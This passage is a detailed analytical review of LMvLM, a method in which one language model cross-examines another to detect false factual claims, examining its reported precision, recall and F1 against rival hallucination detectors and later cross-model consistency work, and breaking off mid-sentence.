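Cohen and colleagues compared LMvLM with four ways to detect a false claim that take less compute. The simplest is to ask the model "Are you sure?" and count "No" as a rejection.

The "I don't know" method adds an instruction to the original question, telling the model to reply only "I don't know" if it isn't sure of the answer. That reply counts as rejecting the model's claim, and any other reply counts as accepting it. As described, the method accepts a claim even when the new answer conflicts with it, so it doesn't use the contradictions that an examiner looks for.

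The in-context version of "I don't know" first shows the model example questions, some with their correct answers and others, which the model had got wrong, with the answer "Don't know". Unlike LMvLM, the method therefore needs a supply of questions with known answers. ChatGPT often misunderstood the task, so Cohen and colleagues report no results for it with this method.

The last rival uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens it writes. For an answer of *n* tokens, the confidence is

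confidence = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

and the program rejects the claim if the confidence falls below a threshold. Multiplying the probabilities penalises long answers. One token with a probability of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.9, while four such tokens give 0.66. Cohen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on training questions. They could not obtain token probabilities for ChatGPT, which left it with only two rivals, both of which depend on the model admitting doubt.

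Each of these methods needs at most one extra call per claim, compared with roughly 24 to 29 for a vote over three examinations. The comparison doesn't include a method that repeats the original question, as SelfCheckGPT and the Oxford method do, using a similar number of calls, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from cross-examination and how much from using the model more.

### The results

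Each cell in the last three columns of the table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order. The figures come from the December 2023 conference version, with the F1 for one ChatGPT examination on Natural Questions corrected to 74.7. The best rival is the one with the highest F1. ChatGPT examined itself and LLaMA-7B, and GPT-3 examined itself.

| Examinee and question set | False claims | One examination | Vote over three | Best rival |
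|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, LAMA | 19.1% | 85.1 / 70.7 / 76.7 | 86.6 / 75.8 / 80.8 | "I don't know": 49.1 / 52.4 / 50.7 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 22.8% | 82.8 / 71.6 / 76.8 | 84.5 / 80.8 / 82.6 | "I don't know": 48.7 / 66.5 / 56.2 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 46.7% | 74.5 / 74.9 / 74.7 | 82.3 / 76.1 / 79.1 | "I don't know": 62.5 / 60.7 / 61.6 |
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 54.4% | 83.6 / 77.1 / 80.2 | 87.0 / 84.0 / 85.4 | "I don't know": 70.0 / 61.1 / 65.2 |
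| GPT-3, LAMA | 20.2% | 78.8 / 69.9 / 74.1 | 80.7 / 77.9 / 79.3 | In-context: 71.5 / 46.3 / 56.2 |
| GPT-3, TriviaQA | 25.8% | 81.6 / 64.6 / 72.1 | 83.1 / 72.1 / 77.2 | In-context: 70.6 / 49.7 / 60.1 |
| GPT-3, Natural Questions | 49.9% | 70.5 / 66.6 / 68.5 | 79.3 / 76.8 / 78.0 | Token probabilities: 56.2 / 72.7 / 63.4 |
| GPT-3, PopQA | 56.1% | 75.5 / 69.1 / 72.2 | 82.2 / 71.4 / 76.4 | Token probabilities: 60.8 / 69.7 / 64.9 |
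| LLaMA-7B, LAMA | 46.1% | 81.1 / 66.4 / 73.0 | 82.9 / 73.9 / 78.1 | Token probabilities: 54.9 / 76.7 / 64.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, TriviaQA | 51.6% | 80.1 / 70.8 / 75.2 | 80.3 / 76.8 / 78.5 | Token probabilities: 56.9 / 85.8 / 68.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | 66.2% | 79.3 / 65.5 / 71.7 | 83.7 / 74.2 / 78.7 | Token probabilities: 64.4 / 63.5 / 63.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, PopQA | 75.1% | 84.9 / 73.6 / 78.8 | 88.3 / 77.4 / 82.5 | Token probabilities: 64.6 / 53.6 / 58.6 |

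The vote beat the best rival in all twelve comparisons, by 10 to 30 F1 points. A single examination also beat the best rival every time, by at least five points.

Cohen and colleagues write in their introduction that cross-examination detects over 70% of false claims with a precision above 80%. The vote meets both conditions in eleven of the twelve rows and narrowly misses the precision threshold in the other, while a single examination meets both in only five. The headline figures therefore describe the vote, which takes more computation than a single examination.

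Cohen and colleagues say the largest gains were in recall. The averages for GPT-3 mostly support this. GPT-3 is the only model they both tested with all four rival methods and used as its own examiner.

| Method | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 76% | 20% |
| "I don't know", in-context version | 72% | 48% |
| "I don't know" | 51% | 43% |
| Token probabilities | 49% | 78% |
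| LMvLM, one examination | 77% | 68% |
| LMvLM, vote over three | 81% | 75% |

A single examination was about as precise as asking "Are you sure?" but caught more than three times as many false claims. GPT-3 seldom admitted an error when asked directly, but its answers to other questions often led it to reject the same kind of claim.

Compared with token probabilities, though, the vote improved only precision. Token probabilities caught slightly more false claims than the vote, but about half of their rejections were mistaken. A lower threshold would have rejected fewer claims, which would probably have improved precision and could not have improved recall. Cohen and colleagues report only one threshold per question set, so their results don't show how many false claims token probabilities would catch at 80% precision.

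The printed F1 of 63.9 for "Are you sure?", a competing method, with ChatGPT on PopQA is clearly wrong, because its precision of 78.4 and recall of 35.7 give an F1 of about 49. The same number appears in an appendix as the score of "I don't know" on PopQA for recognising true claims, so someone may have copied it from there. The error makes "Are you sure?" look better than it was but doesn't change which method did best.

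### From percentages to claims

The table converts two of ChatGPT's results with voting from percentages into counts, to show how many mistakes a user would encounter. The counts are calculated from the reported precision, recall and base rates, assuming 1,000 claims per set. The actual sets must have been somewhat smaller, because unclear claims were removed.

| | LAMA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 191 | 544 |
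| False claims caught | 145 | 457 |
| False claims missed | 46 | 87 |
| True claims | 809 | 456 |
| True claims accepted | 787 | 388 |
| True claims rejected | 22 | 68 |

Precision was about 87% on both sets, even though the examiner rejected 15% of the true claims on PopQA and only 3% of those on LAMA. Precision stayed high on PopQA because so many of the claims there were false.

Cross-examination reduced the error rate by about two-thirds on PopQA and slightly more on LAMA, but some accepted claims were still false. On LAMA, 46 of 833 accepted claims (5.5%) were false, compared with 19.1% of claims before the examination. On PopQA, 87 of 475 accepted claims (18%) were false, compared with 54.4% before.

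With 191 false claims on LAMA, a recall of 76% has a margin of error of about six points in either direction. On PopQA, with 544 false claims, the margin is about three points. Both margins are far smaller than the lead over the rival methods, but they are large enough that small differences between question sets may be due to chance.

The counts for ChatGPT on Natural Questions are less certain. The main results imply that the vote rejected about 76 of 533 true claims, while the appendix, which scores the same verdicts by the claims accepted, implies about 62. The figures agree for LAMA, TriviaQA and PopQA. Cohen and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but the vote performs much better than the competing methods with either count.

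### Rejecting everything

A high F1 can be easy to get when most claims are false. If *C* is the number of false claims caught, *M* the number missed and *W* the number of true claims wrongly rejected, then

F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *M* + *W*)

The number of true claims accepted doesn't appear in this formula, so an examiner earns no direct credit for letting a true claim pass. A program that rejects every claim misses nothing, and its F1 depends only on the base rate *b*:

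F1 = 2*b* / (1 + *b*)

LLaMA-7B made so many errors that a program rejecting every claim would beat the vote on two of the four sets. The table also shows the vote's balanced accuracy, which gives true and false claims equal weight, so a program that rejects everything always scores 50%.

| Question set | False claims | F1, rejecting everything | F1, vote | Balanced accuracy, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
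| LAMA | 46.1% | 63.1 | 78.1 | 80% |
| TriviaQA | 51.6% | 68.1 | 78.5 | 78% |
| Natural Questions | 66.2% | 79.7 | 78.7 | 73% |
| PopQA | 75.1% | 85.8 | 82.5 | 73% |

The examiner rejected about 31% of LLaMA's true claims on PopQA, compared with 13% on LAMA, and the vote's balanced accuracy was seven points lower on PopQA. Its F1 was still more than four points higher there because of PopQA's high base rate.

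Cross-examining LLaMA's PopQA claims produced barely fewer errors than rejecting every claim would have. The vote accepted about 170 false claims and rejected about 77 true ones, giving 247 wrong verdicts, compared with 249 for rejecting everything. Cross-examination was still more useful because it accepted 342 claims, while rejecting everything would leave the user with none. But only about half of the accepted claims were true, which made them too unreliable to use.

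ChatGPT's results are more convincing, because the vote scored at least 14 points higher on every set than rejecting all the claims, which would score between 32 and 70. The margin was smaller on GPT-3's PopQA claims, where rejecting everything scored 71.9, a single examination 72.2 and the vote 76.4. F1 and balanced accuracy can also rank results differently. On ChatGPT's claims, the vote had a higher F1 on PopQA than on LAMA (85.4 and 80.8) but a slightly lower balanced accuracy (84.5% and 86.5%).

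The same comparison suggests that the token-probability method was badly tuned. A high enough threshold makes it reject every claim, so the threshold chosen for the best F1 should score at least about as well as rejecting everything. On LLaMA's PopQA claims, rejecting everything scores 85.8, but the method scored only 58.6. The training questions may have had a different share of false claims, or the threshold may have been tuned for another version of F1. In either case, part of LMvLM's 24-point lead on that set is due to the poor tuning. A well-tuned threshold could have given the method a higher F1 than LMvLM by rejecting nearly everything, but that would not have made it more useful.

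Cohen and colleagues also had models write deliberately false claims, but a test of only false claims has the same flaw at its most extreme, because a method that rejects every claim would score 100%.

### With Wikipedia passages

One of the 2023 experiments more closely resembles a current chatbot with web search. For each question from Natural Questions, a retrieval program found three Wikipedia passages, and GPT-3 answered using them. The share of its claims that were true rose from 50.1% to 66.4%.

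Fewer false claims would normally lower precision, because there would be more true claims to reject by mistake. Instead, precision rose to 87.5%, from 79.3% for the vote without passages, and recall slipped from 76.8% to 75.7%. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of true claims rejected fell from about 20% to about 5%. The best rival, token probabilities, had an F1 of 66.9, compared with a printed 80.3 for LMvLM. (The printed precision and recall give 81.2.)

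The passages may have helped GPT-3 give consistent answers about its true claims. Cohen and colleagues do not say whether GPT-3 still had access to the passages during the examination. If it did, the examination partly tested whether the claim agreed with Wikipedia, which is closer to ordinary fact-checking. If it didn't, the improvement is harder to explain. Perhaps many of the mistaken rejections had come from questions GPT-3 could answer only with help, or perhaps three passages gave it a more precise claim to be questioned on. The result is promising but not settled, because the experiment covers only one model and one question set.

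### No newer measurement of LMvLM

There appears to be no published test of LMvLM on newer models, either as the main method or for comparison with another. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still covers the method, describing it as a technique inspired by legal cross-examination. *Cross-Examiner* is its closest successor, but it scores the questions asked about explanations, so its results don't measure factual accuracy.

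Recent comparisons mostly use methods other than cross-examination. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 detectors with the same procedure on 17 datasets, including TriviaQA. Three of the detectors need only a model's text. One asks the model how confident it is, and the other two, SelfCheckGPT and a measure of shared wording, compare repeated answers. None of these three cross-examines the model about its claim.

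*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) also looks for inconsistencies, here about key facts in a text. It tests SelfCheckGPT and SAC3, a method that rewords the original question and compares the answers, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. SelfCheckGPT used 20 sampled answers, as in its original paper, but SAC3 used only two reworded questions because of limited computing power. Such choices can affect a competing method's score, which is one reason not to compare scores from different papers.

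The comparison is also harder because most newer work reports the AUC, while Cohen and colleagues do not. A rough conversion is possible because an examiner's verdict is a score with only two values, and the AUC of such a score equals its balanced accuracy if ties count as half. ChatGPT's vote would therefore have an AUC of about 0.87 on LAMA and 0.85 on PopQA.

Those values look strong next to some recent ones. In *HalluScan* (2026), the best method had an AUC of only 0.688 over 600 answers. But the answers came from different models and kinds of questions, and Li and colleagues found that a detector's effectiveness depended on both the task and the model, with self-reported confidence varying especially strongly. Even within *HalluScan*, the best method's AUC ranged from 0.555 on open-domain questions to 0.715 on common-sense ones.

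That best method had the model rate its own confidence, which is similar to asking "Are you sure?", one of the weakest rivals to LMvLM in 2023. Comparing repeated answers came second, with an AUC of 0.638. Self-rating may have ranked higher this time because a graded rating extracts more information than a yes or no, or because newer models judge their own answers better. *HalluScan* doesn't separate these explanations, and an AUC of 0.688 is still weak. But the result means LMvLM's lead over direct questions may have shrunk since 2023.

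Newer rivals can also use a second model without a long examination. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) argues that existing methods already come close to the best result possible from one model's repeated answers alone. It therefore adds another model's answers to the same question and combines two measures of disagreement,

score = (1 − λ) × disagreement within the model + λ × disagreement with the other model

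where λ sets how much weight the second model gets. This needs no follow-up questions and no verdict in words. When ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, the obvious control would have been to let ChatGPT answer each question itself and reject any claim that differed from its answer. Cohen and colleagues report no such control.

The hypothesis behind LMvLM has some support from later models. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024), one model questions another and asks follow-up questions based on its answers. On factual and reasoning tasks, models generally answered these follow-ups more accurately if their first answer had been right. An examiner can therefore expect more wrong answers when the claim is false. But a wrong answer helps the examiner only if it conflicts with the claim, and the experiment measured whether answers were accurate, not whether they contradicted the claim.

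### Why the 2023 figures don't carry over

Precision depends on how often the examined model is wrong, so the 2023 figure of about 87% on both LAMA and PopQA can't be applied to a newer model with a different error rate. Suppose a newer model is wrong in 5% of its claims, and the examiner works as well as ChatGPT's vote did in 2023. Out of 1,000 claims, with the rejection rates from LAMA, it would catch 38 of the 50 false claims and reject 26 of the 950 true ones, for a precision of 59%. With the rates from PopQA, it would catch 42 false claims and reject about 142 true ones, for a precision of 23%.

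The rejection rates have probably changed too. Recall depends on which errors remain, and it could fall if newer models have mainly stopped making the careless guesses that questioning exposes most easily. A better examiner could offset this by asking sharper questions and ignoring irrelevant conflicts. Many of ChatGPT's rejections were unclear verdicts, so a model that always gives a clear verdict would behave differently even if it reasoned no better. These changes have opposing effects, and only a new experiment could show which is larger.

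The question sets may also no longer be suitable. All four have been public since 2022 or earlier, so newer models may have been trained on the questions and answers. When a model gets nearly everything right, 1,000 questions produce too few errors to measure recall precisely. With 50 false claims, a recall of 76% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. In an extreme case, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which tests detectors on models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gives no AUC for Llama 3.3 70B on one set of long-text questions because all the answers fell into the same class.

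A new test would need harder questions, a count of true claims wrongly rejected, and competing methods that use as many model calls as the examiner. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. At the *HalluJudge* prices, examining 1,000 claims three times would cost roughly $120 with GPT-5.1.

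## How much depends on the examiner

A stronger examiner may do better because it asks better questions, draws better conclusions from the answers, or already knows whether the claim is true. Anyone choosing an examiner needs to know which of these matters most. If the benefit comes mainly from knowledge, asking the stronger model about the claim directly would take less compute than cross-examination and might work as well.

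### ChatGPT compared with GPT-3

Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT generally did better than GPT-3. They suggest a key reason may be that ChatGPT broke claims into parts far more often. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the vote over three examinations, calculated from their figures for precision, recall and base rates.

| Question set | ChatGPT examining ChatGPT | GPT-3 examining GPT-3 | ChatGPT examining LLaMA-7B |
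|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 86.5% | 86.6% | 80.4% |
| TriviaQA | 88.2% | 83.5% | 78.4% |
| Natural Questions | 80.9% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| PopQA | 84.5% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

When each model examined itself, ChatGPT led GPT-3 by 2.5 to 8.7 points on three sets and was level with it on LAMA. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examiner, because the models had different setup prompts and each examined its own claims. Their error rates were within about three points of each other on every set, but GPT-3 may have answered questions about its true claims less consistently. In that case, any examiner would have done worse when examining GPT-3.

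The results also fit poorly with the idea that ChatGPT led because its questions broke claims into parts. Such questions should help least with simple facts, which have no useful parts. That fits LAMA, a set of simple facts on which ChatGPT had no lead, but PopQA also consists of simple facts, and ChatGPT's lead was largest there.

GPT-3's own examinations slightly support the idea. If half of its 24 correct verdicts in the sample were rejections, about four of the five examinations in which it broke a claim into parts exposed a false claim. Five examinations are far too few to settle the question.

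### Deliberately false claims

Cohen and colleagues also tested both examiners on deliberately false claims. They told each model to answer a question incorrectly, then checked that the right answer did not appear in the text. The table compares how often a single examination rejected these claims with how often it rejected the model's ordinary errors.

| Question set | GPT-3, ordinary errors | GPT-3, deliberate falsehoods | ChatGPT, ordinary errors | ChatGPT, deliberate falsehoods |
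|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 69.9% | 65.7% | 70.7% | 83.6% |
| TriviaQA | 64.6% | 98.4% | 71.6% | 97.9% |
| Natural Questions | 66.6% | 89.9% | 74.9% | 90.4% |
| PopQA | 69.1% | 83.1% | 77.1% | 88.8% |

Deliberate falsehoods were easier to catch than ordinary errors in seven of the eight comparisons. A model instructed to answer wrongly may be able to produce the right answer, and may give it as soon as the examiner asks. ChatGPT could answer 77.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so its ordinary errors all come from the other 22.8%.

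ChatGPT's ability to answer the questions correctly can't fully explain why it catches more deliberate falsehoods than ordinary errors. Suppose it caught every deliberate falsehood on questions it could answer and 71.6% on the rest, the same rate as for its ordinary errors. It would then have caught 93.5% overall, but it caught 97.9%. Deliberate falsehoods therefore seem easier to catch even when the model can't answer correctly. When told to answer wrongly, it gives something other than its best guess. When the examiner then asks the question normally, it gives its best guess, which contradicts the earlier claim even if both are wrong.

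Many of the claims were also so absurd that an examiner could reject them without asking any questions. One was that Fontenay is in Antarctica, and another was that Wanlockhead, a Scottish village, is the highest village in France.

On LAMA, however, GPT-3 rejected fewer deliberate falsehoods than ordinary errors. Some of the claims counted as false may have been true. For example, Cohen and colleagues print a claim from PopQA, "Red Velvet is a type of cake", which is true of the cake but was counted as false because the expected answer was about music. LAMA may have more such cases, since many of its unfinished sentences can be truthfully completed in several ways.

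The test is weak evidence about which model is the better examiner, because each model again examined its own claims. The share of claims rejected was 18 percentage points higher for ChatGPT than for GPT-3 on LAMA, but the two were within a point of each other on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

### What ChatGPT knew about LLaMA's claims

When ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, all four rival methods relied on LLaMA's own output. The vote beat the best of them by 10 to 24 F1 points, but some of that lead may come from ChatGPT's knowledge, and the results don't show how much.

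The missing control would have ChatGPT answer each question itself. The two models' accuracies determine the control's lowest possible score, assuming that both models got the same questions and that a program could match their answers perfectly. On LAMA, ChatGPT was right 80.9% of the time and LLaMA 53.9%.

The least favourable case for this control is that ChatGPT answered correctly every question that LLaMA did, and gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong. The control would then catch LLaMA's errors on 27.0% of the questions, miss them on 19.1%, and reject no true claims. Recall would be 27.0/46.1, or 58.6%, and F1 would be 73.9, compared with 73.0 for a single cross-examination.

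The control would do better if the models made different mistakes. If half of their shared failures on LAMA involved different wrong answers, its F1 would be at least 83, compared with 78.1 for the vote. Tan and colleagues report that different models share few of their self-consistent errors, which would favour the control. The control would be less reliable on Natural Questions and PopQA, where ChatGPT was wrong about half the time and could have rejected many of LLaMA's true claims.

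ChatGPT doesn't seem to have made full use of its knowledge as an examiner. Its balanced accuracy was 6 to 11 points lower on LLaMA's claims than on its own claims. If its verdicts had depended mainly on its knowledge, LLaMA's errors should have been easier to catch, because many of them concerned facts that ChatGPT could state correctly. LLaMA's answers probably influenced the verdicts, and a small model's bad answers can make a true claim look false. The questioning may even have made ChatGPT's judgement worse in this pairing.

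### Judging without questioning

More recent work shows what a judge can do with no questioning at all. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, built a judge from Qwen 2.5, a model with seven billion parameters. It sees only a question and an answer. It chooses criteria such as factual accuracy and consistency of dates, gives each a weight and a score from 1 to 10, and combines them:

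score = *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ

where *s* is the score on each criterion and the weights *w* add up to 1. The program averages five such judgements.

In one example, the judge grades the answer "Norway" to the question of where the 1948 Winter Olympics took place. It gives 60% of the weight to factual accuracy, notes that the Games were in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and scores the answer 1. The criteria organise the reply, but the judge catches the error because it knows where the Games took place.

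Yang and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The reward for each judgement was

reward = 1 − |judge's score − target score| / 9

The target score came from BLEURT, a program that measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Training the judge therefore required thousands of reference answers, although using it requires none.

On TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge had an AUC of 0.665 before training and 0.863 afterwards. Self-evaluation, in which a model estimates whether its own answer is right, scored 0.561. Yang and colleagues credit the criteria with the rise from 0.561 to 0.665, but the judge that applied them was Qwen, so part of that gain may come from using a different model.

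The trained judge's lead also depended heavily on how the researchers decided which answers were true. The table compares BLEURT's labels with those from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that checked each answer against the reference.

| Method | AUC with BLEURT labels | AUC with DeepSeek labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the answer's words were | 0.806 | 0.538 |
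| SelfCheckGPT | 0.746 | 0.714 |
| SAPLMA | 0.785 | 0.800 |
| Trained criteria judge | 0.863 | 0.804 |

With DeepSeek's labels, the judge led SAPLMA by only 0.004. Yang and colleagues trained SAPLMA on labels from the same source as the test labels, so some of its success with BLEURT may come from learning how BLEURT assigns labels. An AUC of 0.80 is still substantial for a method that reads one short answer and asks no questions. It is also close enough to the results of cross-examination that nobody should credit the questions with an improvement unless the same examiner has also judged the claims directly.

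Repeating the judgement added little. With BLEURT labels, the AUC was 0.852 for one judgement and 0.863 for the average of either five or ten.

### Small examiners

Cohen and colleagues expected LMvLM to work less well with models under about ten billion parameters. The examiner in particular must follow instructions and reason over a fairly long record, which in 2023 mostly larger models could do. They did not test this, since they used LLaMA-7B only as an examinee. No later study appears to have tested a small model that conducts the whole examination.

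Small models have since become more useful as judges. Yang and colleagues' judge has seven billion parameters and can write criteria in a fixed format. Before training, it was only moderately better than guessing. Once trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, it also judged answers from the 70-billion-parameter version with an AUC of 0.869. A judge can therefore be much smaller than the model it checks, at least after training and on short trivia answers.

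A weaker second model can also supply useful evidence, as long as some of its mistakes differ from the first model's. In the TriviaQA tests of *Verify when Uncertain*, adding answers from a weaker model could help detect errors by Llama 3 70B.

Two studies of models' internal activations give conflicting evidence. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained small classifiers on the activations of five models and used them to find errors in other models' text. Classifiers built on larger models consistently did better, which suggests that the ability of the model reading the text matters even when it asks no questions.

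*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) compares how well a model's own activations and those of external models reveal where a false passage begins. The external models include a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. One external model located these points better than Mistral-7B did in its own text. But that result comes from one pair of models and 57 starting points, and self-detection did slightly better with two of the simpler classifiers. Neither study tests whether a small model can ask good questions.

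### The same model or another one

An examiner that is the same model as the examinee is likely to share its mistakes, while a different model may have different knowledge. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* presents Finch-ZK, a system that compares a response with answers from several models without asking questions about the response's claims.

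Finch-ZK collects ten new answers to the original prompt from a mix of Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. It also varies the prompt, for example by rephrasing it, splitting it into smaller questions or asking for a long answer. A judge, normally the small model Claude 3 Haiku, then compares every sentence of the response with every new answer.

| Judge's finding | Score | Weight |
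|---|---|---|
| The new answer supports the sentence | 0 | 2 |
| The new answer doesn't settle it | 0.5 | 1 |
| The new answer contradicts the sentence | 1 | 4 |

The sentence's score is the weighted average, and the system flags the sentence at 0.67 or above. It rejects the whole response if it flags any sentence. If six answers contradict a sentence and four support it, the score is 24/32, or 0.75. Two contradictions are enough for the same score (12/16) if the other eight answers don't settle it, but five contradictions and five supporting answers give 20/30, just below the threshold.

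The researchers tested detection on FELM, a set of 847 questions with responses from ChatGPT and human labels for each sentence. For whole responses, Finch-ZK had an F1 of 65.1, compared with 62.0 when all ten samples came from Claude 4 Sonnet. Because ChatGPT wrote the responses, Claude was already an outside model, so the experiment compares one outside model with four, not self-checking with checking by other models. The gain for single sentences was only 0.7 points.

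A test of correction comes closer to the right comparison. Claude 4 Sonnet answered 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and Finch-ZK used new answers to the same questions to find and correct Claude's mistakes. Claude's accuracy stayed at 71.7% when all the new answers came from Claude itself, but rose to 75.8% when they came from the mix of models.

That result favours outside models, but the difference is only eight questions. The other models could also have supplied correct answers that Claude didn't know, so they may have corrected more errors without being better at detecting them.

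### The same evidence, a different judge

Finch-ZK provides better evidence about the judge because the researchers tested different judges with the same kinds of samples. The table gives results for whole responses on FELM. "Together" means that the judge compared all the sentences with a sample in one call.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, sentence by sentence | 83.8% | 53.2% | 65.1 |
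| Claude 3 Haiku, together | 69.8% | 73.8% | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, sentence by sentence | 72.5% | 80.5% | 76.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, together | 69.4% | 84.4% | 76.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, together | 65.6% | 85.8% | 74.3 |

Replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Llama 4 Scout as the judge raised F1 by 11.2 points, far more than mixing the sampled models did. The scores also correlated better with the human labels, at 0.71 instead of 0.63, so the improvement didn't come only from rejecting a larger share of responses. Haiku also did much better when it compared all the sentences at once.

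The most capable judge did not always perform best. Llama 4 Scout beat Claude 4 Sonnet at judging whole responses, although the researchers class Scout among the weaker models for generating samples. On single sentences, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest F1, at 56.1.

These results suggest that an examiner's ability to recognise a contradiction may matter more than where the evidence comes from. They don't fully separate that ability from knowledge, because the judge also saw the original question and could have recognised an error without the samples. But knowledge alone was not enough for GPT-4 in an earlier test on FELM, where it judged the responses directly and had an F1 of 48.3, or 53.8 when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4 is much older than the models that supplied Finch-ZK's samples, so the gap between its scores and Finch-ZK's is not a fair measure of what the samples add.

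### An experiment that could separate the effects

A decisive experiment would have several examiners test the same claims. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) shows why the claims must stay fixed. Detectors appeared more accurate on larger models, but those models also made fewer errors, and a detector that never flags an error is 95% accurate on a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

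The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how often the model is wrong, because a detector that guesses at random scores about as high as the base rate. That study switches to this measure on the mistaken grounds that it doesn't. Testing every examiner on the same claims avoids the problem with either measure.

The prompts must stay fixed too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) changed only the instructions given to a model that looked for errors in written reasoning, and the share of omissions the model found ranged from 31% to 90%. It found the most with a prompt aimed at omissions, but that prompt also raised its false alarms on sound reasoning from 20% to 50% and made it worse at finding other errors. Differences this large could easily hide a difference between examiners or be mistaken for one.

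The experiment should then separate asking from judging. One model would conduct the examination, and another would read the record and give the verdict. *Cross-Examiner*, with its separate checker, already divides the work in a similar way. Let A(*q*, *v*) be the balanced accuracy when model *q* asks the questions and model *v* gives the verdict, and let D(*v*) be the balanced accuracy when *v* judges the claim directly, without questions. For a strong model S and a weak model W,

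gain from better questions = A(S, W) − A(W, W)

gain from a better judge = A(W, S) − A(W, W)

gain from questioning = A(S, S) − D(S)

Suppose cross-examination is 85% accurate with the strong model as examiner and 72% with the weak one. If the strong model is 83% accurate when it judges claims directly, its questions add only two points, and most users should skip them. If it is only 70% accurate that way, the questions add 15 points.

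The gain from a better judge still reflects both reasoning and knowledge. Some verdicts should therefore use records with placeholders for names, such as "Person A" for "Augustus". The judge could still see that Person A was clean-shaven but couldn't recall facts about Augustus. This would underestimate some judges, because some contradictions can be spotted only with background knowledge, such as the rule linking a solid's faces, edges and vertices.

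The claims should be ordinary errors and true statements from a model that is not one of the examiners, so that no examiner has to judge its own mistakes, which is especially difficult. A second set of claims from one of the examiners would show how much harder that is. With 500 false claims and two examiners that disagree about a fifth of them, the difference in recall would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

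Three models could each examine 1,000 claims, give a verdict on all three sets of records and judge every claim directly. That would take about 36,000 calls and cost roughly $150 at the GPT-5.1 price of $0.004 per call.

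## False claims that survive and true claims that are rejected

Many wrong verdicts follow wrong answers from the examinee. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, half of which had ended in the wrong verdict, and noted which ones contained at least one incorrect answer.

| Claim and verdict | Examinations with a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| False claim, accepted | About 80% |
| False claim, rejected | About 50% |
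| True claim, rejected | 45% |
| True claims overall | About 14% |

The last row seems to cover every true claim in the sample, whatever the verdict. If so, the examiners rejected at most about 22 true claims, and the 45% amounts to ten examinations or fewer.

A wrong answer can expose a false claim by contradicting it, or help the claim survive by agreeing with it. Suppose an examiner questions 100 false claims and catches 70, about the average for a single examination when ChatGPT and GPT-3 examined themselves. By the percentages above, the examinee gave at least one wrong answer when questioned on 59 of the 100 claims, and the examiner missed 24 of those 59, or 41%. The examinee answered every question correctly on the other 41, and the examiner missed six of them, or 15%.

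Cohen and colleagues suggest that false claims survive because the examinee's false beliefs agree with one another. This explanation can't account for the six misses where every answer was correct. In those cases, the examiner either asked nothing relevant to the error or overlooked a conflict between the answers and the claim. The explanation may not account for all of the other 24 misses either, because wrong answers can be irrelevant to the claim and don't always agree with each other.

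### Eight vertices

Cohen and colleagues print one transcript in which an examiner accepts ChatGPT's false claim that an octahedron has eight vertices. The table compares the examinee's answers with some real solids.

| | Faces | Edges | Vertices | Edges meeting at each vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinee's answers | 8 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Regular octahedron | 8 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Cube | 6 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
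| Two separate tetrahedra | 8 | 12 | 8 | 3 |

The examinee was right about the faces and edges but gave the vertex numbers of a cube. An examiner that only counted the edges from the faces and from the vertices would miss the error, because both counts give 12. Eight triangles have 24 sides, and two sides meet at each edge. Eight vertices with three edges each have 24 edge ends, and each edge has two ends.

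The answers still break Euler's formula, the rule for convex solids mentioned earlier, because vertices minus edges plus faces comes to 4 (8 − 12 + 8) instead of 2. They do fit two separate tetrahedra, which is why the simple counts work. The examiner could have calculated the right number of vertices from the examinee's two correct answers, as 2 + 12 − 8 = 6. The claim is also false if "octahedron" means any solid with eight flat faces, because those with eight vertices have 14 edges, not 12.

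The examinee's last answer contained a contradiction that can be seen without a formula. When the examiner asked whether all the vertices are the same distance from the centre, the examinee said no and described two types, one at the corners and one at the centre of each face. With eight faces, there would be eight vertices at the face centres plus those at the corners, so the total would be more than eight. The examiner accepted the claim without asking a follow-up question.

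This examinee's answers were inconsistent. It was right about the faces and edges but wrong about the vertices, and its answer about their distance from the centre made no sense. The examiner failed to put these answers together. Cohen and colleagues don't report how often the answers in failed examinations contradicted each other, so we don't know how many of the other accepted claims are like this. A better examiner could catch the octahedron error from the same record, but no examiner could find a contradiction if the examinee's answers were all consistent.

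### Errors that never change

A model that gives the same false answer every time leaves the examiner with less to find. Tan and colleagues define such a self-consistent error strictly. The model first answers a question with randomness turned off, then answers the same question *k* more times with randomness on. If the first answer, *r*₀, is wrong and

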